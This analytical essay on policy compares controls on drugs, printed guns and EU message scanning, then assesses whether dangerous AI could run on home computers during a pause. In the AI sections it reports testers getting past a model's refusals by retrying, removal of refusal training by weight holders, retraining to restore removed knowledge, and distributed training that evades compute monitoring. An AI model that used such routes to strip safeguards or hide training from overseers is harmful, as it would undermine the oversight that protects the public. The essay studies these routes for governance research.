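### Illicit synthetic drugs

Drug control begins with ingredients too. A 1988 UN convention requires governments to monitor trade in the chemicals that traffickers need, but chemists can often replace one ingredient with another. In 2017 governments placed international controls on two ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Traffickers switched to others, and governments added five more in 2022 and 2024.

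The amounts are also very small. A commission set up by Congress estimated in 2022 that 3 to 5 tonnes of pure fentanyl would meet a year's illegal US demand for opioids. One lorry could carry that. In 2023 nearly 73,000 Americans died of overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl.

Stricter controls on one ingredient changed how Americans got methamphetamine. A federal law passed in 2006 requires anyone who buys cold medicines containing that ingredient to show identification and sign a register. Reported discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories and related sites fell from nearly 24,000 in 2004 to about 900 in 2019. The law greatly reduced home production, but Mexican traffickers replaced the lost supply with large shipments. The register was meant to catch a few drug makers, but it also recorded millions of people who were buying medicine for colds.

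Police have repeatedly wanted to look further into private life. In one American case, federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2001 that they needed a warrant, even though the camera showed only how warm the outside walls were.

Phone records had less protection. From 1992 to 2013 the US Drug Enforcement Administration secretly collected records of nearly all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries that it linked to drug trafficking. This was mass surveillance for an ordinary crime, though the records did not include what callers said. The program began nine years before the September 11 attacks, so governments do not need a threat to civilization to collect data on everyone.

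European police took a narrower approach with EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. French investigators broke into it in 2020 and read messages from its users, who numbered about 60,000. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. It also exposed users whom nobody had individually suspected, though it affected far fewer people than a search of every phone would have.

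### 3D-printed guns

The design for a 3D-printed gun is a computer file, so it spreads even more easily than a drug recipe. In 2013 the American activist Cody Wilson published plans for a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. He then took them down at the government's request, but other sites kept copies.

3D printers are no longer scarce either. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports an industry estimate that their number rose from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, with some now costing only a few hundred dollars. Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns found in criminal cases in 2017, and almost 27,500 in 2023. The government did not say how many of these were made with printers, and many people assemble untraceable guns from kits.

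About a third of American states restrict homemade guns, mostly by regulating the people who make or own them. A New York law signed in May 2026 is the first to target 3D printers themselves. Expert panels will develop standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks anything too similar. Manufacturers won't have to install the software before 2029, and the requirement could start later if a panel decides the technology isn't ready.

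California now has a similar law. In June its legislature was considering a ban on selling printers without blocking software (Amir, 2026, *California moves to ban the sale of 3D printers*). By October the state had adopted a rule, but its main requirement cannot start until the standards organization ASTM acts (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Existing machines are exempt. So as of December 2026, neither state requires anyone to use a printer with blocking software.

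The software may not work well. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. Stricter software would also block more harmless objects. If 3 million printers each made 100 objects a year and the software wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would stop 300,000 harmless prints annually.

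Governments have had more success with banknotes. Central banks print a recognizable pattern on each note, and many photocopiers and image-editing programs will not copy a note when they detect the pattern. Gun parts are harder to recognize because they carry no such pattern, and a spring or tube for a gun may look much like one for a vacuum cleaner.

The printer laws would still bring automatic checks into private homes. The software would examine every owner's designs, whether or not anyone suspected the owner of a crime. A printer can refuse to print a gun design without sending information to anyone. If it also reported each refusal to the police, the scheme would come much closer to mass surveillance. Exempting old machines limits the scheme's reach but leaves millions of printers that can still make guns.

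### Private messages in the European Union

The European dispute concerns child sexual abuse, including the sharing of images that people can copy for free and send over the same messaging services everyone else uses. Companies can look for known images by comparing messages with a database. They can also use software to look for new images or for grooming, where an adult approaches a child to abuse them, but these searches produce more errors because there is no exact match to find.

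In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules that could force companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies would have to scan encrypted messages on the user's phone or computer, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. By November 2025 the EU's national governments had dropped compulsory scanning from their position but kept voluntary scanning. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, called the compromise a "Trojan Horse" that legitimized mass surveillance.

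An exception to EU privacy law allowed voluntary scanning until 3 April 2026. On 26 March, the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against an extension (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exception lapsed. In Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed concern, saying that reports from such scanning were crucial to criminal investigations.

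Parliament later accepted a new exception, and the national governments approved it on 23 July. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily.

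Parliament and the governments still disagree about permanent rules. Parliament wants searches aimed at particular suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming without such limits, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). After talks on 29 September, the Irish presidency, which negotiates for the governments, admitted that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages (Alexandersson, *Chat Control 2*, 2026).

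Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encryption out, but a document leaked on 1 December contained an Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, Reuter reports. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists also signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The governments' ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the interim rules continue until 2028.

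Supporters of scanning have a strong case that it produces many leads. The centre-right EPP Group in the Parliament claims in *Immediate child protection online is essential* that up to 99 per cent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches, and that the gap in the law caused as many as 55,000 missed reports a day. The second figure is doubtful because it amounts to about 20 million a year, which is close to the number that the American clearing house for such material received worldwide in 2024. Many reports also concern the same image or turn out not to involve a crime, so the number of reports does not show how many children the police can rescue.

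Scanning already checks the unencrypted messages of nearly every user of a participating service, including people nobody suspects. That makes it the broadest of the controls now operating in these six cases. It is still much narrower than a freedom tag, because the software looks for one kind of crime and people can use an encrypted service instead.

### Do choke points predict narrow monitoring?

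| Technology | What is scarce | Whom the controls mainly monitor | Monitoring of homes or personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and the plants that make it | Nuclear operators and states | No serious pressure |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients and large production sites | Chemical companies and states | Little pressure, even in Japan after Aum |
| Synthetic DNA | Companies that make it to order | Suppliers and customers with sensitive orders | Proposed for benchtop machines, so far mostly voluntary |
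| Synthetic drugs | A few ingredients, which traffickers can often replace | Chemical traders, suspects and some shoppers | Courts limited searches of homes, but the US collected phone records in bulk |
| Printed guns | Very little | Gun makers and owners | Adopted for new printers in two states, but not yet in force |
| Abuse images | Very little | Users of services that scan | Voluntary scanning adopted, compulsory scanning of encrypted messages dropped |

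In these cases, monitoring has mostly been narrow where the technology had choke points. If an attacker needs materials or equipment from one of a few plants or suppliers, inspectors can monitor those instead of the public. Advocates of an AI pause propose registers of AI chips that would work in a similar way.

The lack of a choke point is a much weaker predictor of mass surveillance. It has created pressure to examine what people do at home or on their devices, but courts and parliaments have often resisted, and criminals have continued to get drugs and guns. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, in which he does not predict that governments would choose to prevent the harm.

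Calls to put checks on private devices grow when a company can no longer see what its customers are doing. A supplier can screen mail-order DNA, and a company that runs a messaging server can scan unencrypted messages. Benchtop synthesizers and encryption remove those opportunities, so people who want to keep checking propose software on the user's own device. Printed guns similarly bypass gun dealers and their background checks. A technology can therefore lose a point where its users could be checked, even if the number of people who want to misuse it stays the same.

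Six cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since they differ in other ways. States build nuclear weapons, and other states can threaten or bribe them into stopping. Most drug users and gun owners are private citizens who can vote, so democracies might monitor them less, regardless of how much monitoring it would take to control drugs or guns.

The biggest difference between drugs or guns and a technology that could destroy a city is how much failure a society can bear. Synthetic opioids killed about one American in 4,600 in 2023, but the country kept functioning. The 27,500 homemade guns recovered that year were also a serious problem, but each could hurt only a few people. If each had been able to destroy a city, controls that let so many through would have been almost worthless. Police would have had to stop almost every attempt, and no drug or gun control has come close to that.

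People might also accept far more surveillance if they feared for their lives. Japan did not greatly expand surveillance after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, when the police knew which group to watch. The United States began collecting domestic phone records in bulk after September 11, when officials feared plotters they could not name. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would leave every government fearing unknown plotters, with a much stronger reason to search everyone.

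## Whether dangerous AI will come within reach of ordinary computers

AI could come to resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes", hypothetical weapons that anyone could make from common materials, if people could get dangerous abilities from computers they already own. Governments control enriched uranium by inspecting a small number of plants, but they could not control such AI in the same way.

An ordinary person might train a dangerous model from scratch, run one that a developer has published, or retrain a published model to do things its developer tried to prevent. Training from scratch takes by far the most computing, so it will probably be the last of these to become possible on home computers. Running a model takes much less computing but a lot of memory. People can already do small retraining jobs at home.

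### Training a model from scratch

A gaming card that performs 200 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second would complete about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the card runs at a third of its capacity, it completes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 500 years.

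Suppose that better methods divide the computing needed for a given capability by *r* each year, and that buyers get *h* times as much computing for the same money. One card could then match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with a year's work after

*t* = ln 500 / ln(*r* × *h*) years.

If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year and cards do not improve, *t* is 5.7 years. But computing prices have halved every two to three years, which gives buyers about 30 per cent more computing for their money each year. If that continues, *t* falls to 4.6 years.

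| Yearly fall in the computing needed | 10²⁴ FLOP run, better methods only | 10²⁴ FLOP run, better methods and cards | Largest known run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), better methods and cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 24 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 20-fold | 2.1 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

Someone who bought eight cards for about $20,000 would get there a year and a half sooner at the threefold rate. But the calculation doesn't account for memory. Training requires storing several extra numbers for every parameter, so a card with 32 gigabytes can comfortably train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. Larger models need tricks that slow training.

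Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Anyone has been able to download it since January 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would now produce a model somewhat better than R1 but still well behind the best models. The last column of the table is therefore the most worrying, because it shows when one card could match the largest run known today.

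### How fast training is getting cheaper

By the usual estimate, the computing a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The estimate comes from 231 models released in that period, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year between 2023 and 2025, and predicts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year.

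MIRI takes one level of capability at a time, finds the models that each reached it with less compute than any before, and draws a line through them. Only a handful of models lie on each line, so a single pair can distort the result. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would amount to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

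It also matters who can use the improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the gains up to 2023. They replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold.

Most of the historical gain in efficiency seems to have come from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how large such differences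 could be with a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

Someone training an AI model at home would miss the efficiency gains that appear only in huge runs. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, improvements that work at any scale raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9 per cent a year. At that rate, even with better hardware, one graphics card would take almost 18 years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

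Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is probably too low. They ran experiments of no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. They also left out most of the effect of better training data, which may be the biggest source of recent progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a real case of falling training costs. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. A small model called nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. By the essay's rough estimate, cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, more efficient use of the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8.

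This 600-fold fall took seven years and is slightly larger than the 500-fold gap between one gaming card and a 10²⁴ FLOP run. Both models are small, so little of the fall came from gains that need huge runs. If the same pace continued, one card could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in about seven years and the largest known run in about fourteen. This is only one example, but unlike most of the other estimates, it describes the kind of training people could do at home.

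### How a pause would change these rates

All these estimates come from years in which developers kept building larger models, and small models benefited from that. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation does not take a small model beyond the large one it learns from, so during a pause, people at home could use it to approach the best model available to them but would need another method to overtake it.

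Distillation may also explain why AI models have become much cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better methods account for about a threefold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that threefold fall to distillation from ever better large models. Kembery describes a related "slipstream effect", in which large models automate research and help people make dangerous models smaller. If either account is right, a pause on large models would also slow the improvement of small ones.

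Limits on hardware might slow research too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that researchers needed large amounts of computing to develop and test the most important ones. Barnett assumed instead that progress in methods comes mostly from small-scale work. If the review is right, governments could slow that progress considerably by controlling chips, and would have less need to police what researchers say to each other.

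### Running a published model

The developer of a published model has already paid for its training, so a user only has to run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open model, it measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

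On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier closed model had reached 337 about three months before. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

General scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on private tests than on public ones, whose questions can end up in training data. Tests of particular dangerous skills are more relevant than general scores. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later measurement.

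| Comparison | How far the best open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Raschka, overall score, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American open model) |
| Epoch AI, overall score, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
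| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap is still shrinking, though the two organizations use different tests.

The best open models do not fit on home computers, and they are getting larger. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and that Kimi K3 had nearly three times as many a year later. Enough gaming cards to hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $110,000. Someone could keep most of the model on an ordinary disk and load parts of it as needed, but it would run so slowly that it would be useless for conversation. It might still be useful to a patient attacker who needed only a few answers.

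Much smaller models are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that a model running on one gaming card can match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It based this estimate on models such as EXAONE 4.0, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025. EXAONE has 32 billion parameters, so a compressed copy needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. It answered 74 per cent of difficult science questions correctly on one test. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, had scored 75 per cent.

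Hacking skill may take longer to reach home computers. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single gaming graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. GLM-5.2, a large open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well in AISI's hacking tests as the best closed models of November 2025 to February 2026. If Osman is right, this level of hacking skill will take about two years to spread from the best closed models to a gaming card.

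People without powerful computers can rent them. AISI had models attempt a long simulated attack on a corporate network. It estimated that each attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. Governments could require rental companies to check their customers, but nobody is in a position to check what people run on their own machines.

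### Retraining and missing knowledge

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Its own testers did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task, because they got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing it from the training data. This is probably hard for hacking, which relies heavily on the ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have. It may work better for subjects that matter less to a model's everyday uses, such as how to make a germ deadlier.

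Users can also put missing knowledge back into a model by retraining it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of a word, so retraining a 32-billion-parameter model on the equivalent of several hundred books takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One gaming card could do this in three or four days if the user adjusted only a small part of the model so that the job fitted in memory. MIRI's draft would ban retraining only above 10²³ FLOP, 5,000 times as much. An attacker would still have to find good training material, and for some weapons that may be the hardest part.

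### Spreading a training run over many sites

People could also pool many small computers. The chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let separate sites exchange results less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this low-bandwidth training to make limits on computing harder to maintain, because it would let people use scattered hardware and gaming graphics cards.

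If spreading the work across cards caused no loss of efficiency, 500 gaming cards could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a year. If it halved their efficiency, the run would need 1,000. The largest known run would need 250,000 cards for a year even without any loss, and the memory problem would also be harder to solve.

A thousand volunteers would struggle to keep such a project secret, since any one of them might talk. A company or a state could own all the sites itself and involve far fewer people, but sales records might reveal the large number of chips it would have to buy. Spreading a run over many sites therefore hides it better from satellites and searches of electricity records than from informers and chip tracking.

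### Why wide access might matter less

The newest and most capable models may always need large clusters. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of computing power more than they have helped small developers. Smaller companies can still come close. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". But such a company still has much more computing power than any household.

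Keeping the best models in data centres would help if the danger came from one model being more capable than all others, as it might with a superintelligence that could outwit them. It would help much less against a terrorist who wants to make a plague, because if a small model is good enough for that, it remains good enough when better models exist.

However, defenders could use better models than attackers who rely on open ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A software company with access to those closed models could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good.

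Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. A defender with a stronger model might therefore find a flaw first and still expose users, unless developers kept the fix private until the update arrived.

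Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

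Better defences could also force attackers to use more capable models. Suppose better defences doubled the computing needed to train a dangerous model each year, while better methods and cards together cut the number of cards needed by a factor of 3.9. The number of cards needed would then fall by a factor of only 1.95 a year, and a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would come within reach of a single card in about nine years instead of 4.6. If defences raised the requirement as fast as methods and cards lowered it, a single card would never be enough.

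Defenses could keep up with hacking as AI improves, because software companies can use the same advances as attackers. They are much less likely to keep up with germs, because vaccines and air filters take a long time to make and install even if AI designs them quickly.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because other people can run their copies on machines it cannot see. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and the police deleted 99.9 per cent of the copies, a hundred would remain, and their owners could make more.

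If open models keep trailing closed ones by three to seven months, a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands has about that long after the capability first appears in a closed model to stop every developer in the world from publishing an equally capable one. A government that waited for evidence of harm would probably act too late. An American ban alone would not be enough, since the best open models are Chinese.

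A pause that began now would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and every earlier open model in circulation. That matters less if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. None of these models is close to superintelligence, and getting them there would probably still require a large training run, which inspectors could look for. MIRI's draft warns that delaying a pause would make superintelligence harder to prevent too, because powerful hardware may spread and the choke points in the chip supply chain may weaken.

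A late pause would do much less against people who misuse existing models. It could stop new capabilities from spreading, but it could not recall models that developers had already published. People would also keep compressing and distilling the large open models, so some of those models' abilities would probably reach gaming graphics cards even if nobody trained anything larger.

Governments do not need to search people's computers for today's open models as long as societies can cope with the misuse. That would change if a developer published a model that could help almost anyone cause a catastrophe and ran on a gaming graphics card. Limits on chips and training would come too late. Governments would have to rely on defences and on controlling whatever else an attacker needed, such as laboratory supplies. If those measures failed, they would have to search everyone's computers for the model,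 since anyone might have a copy.
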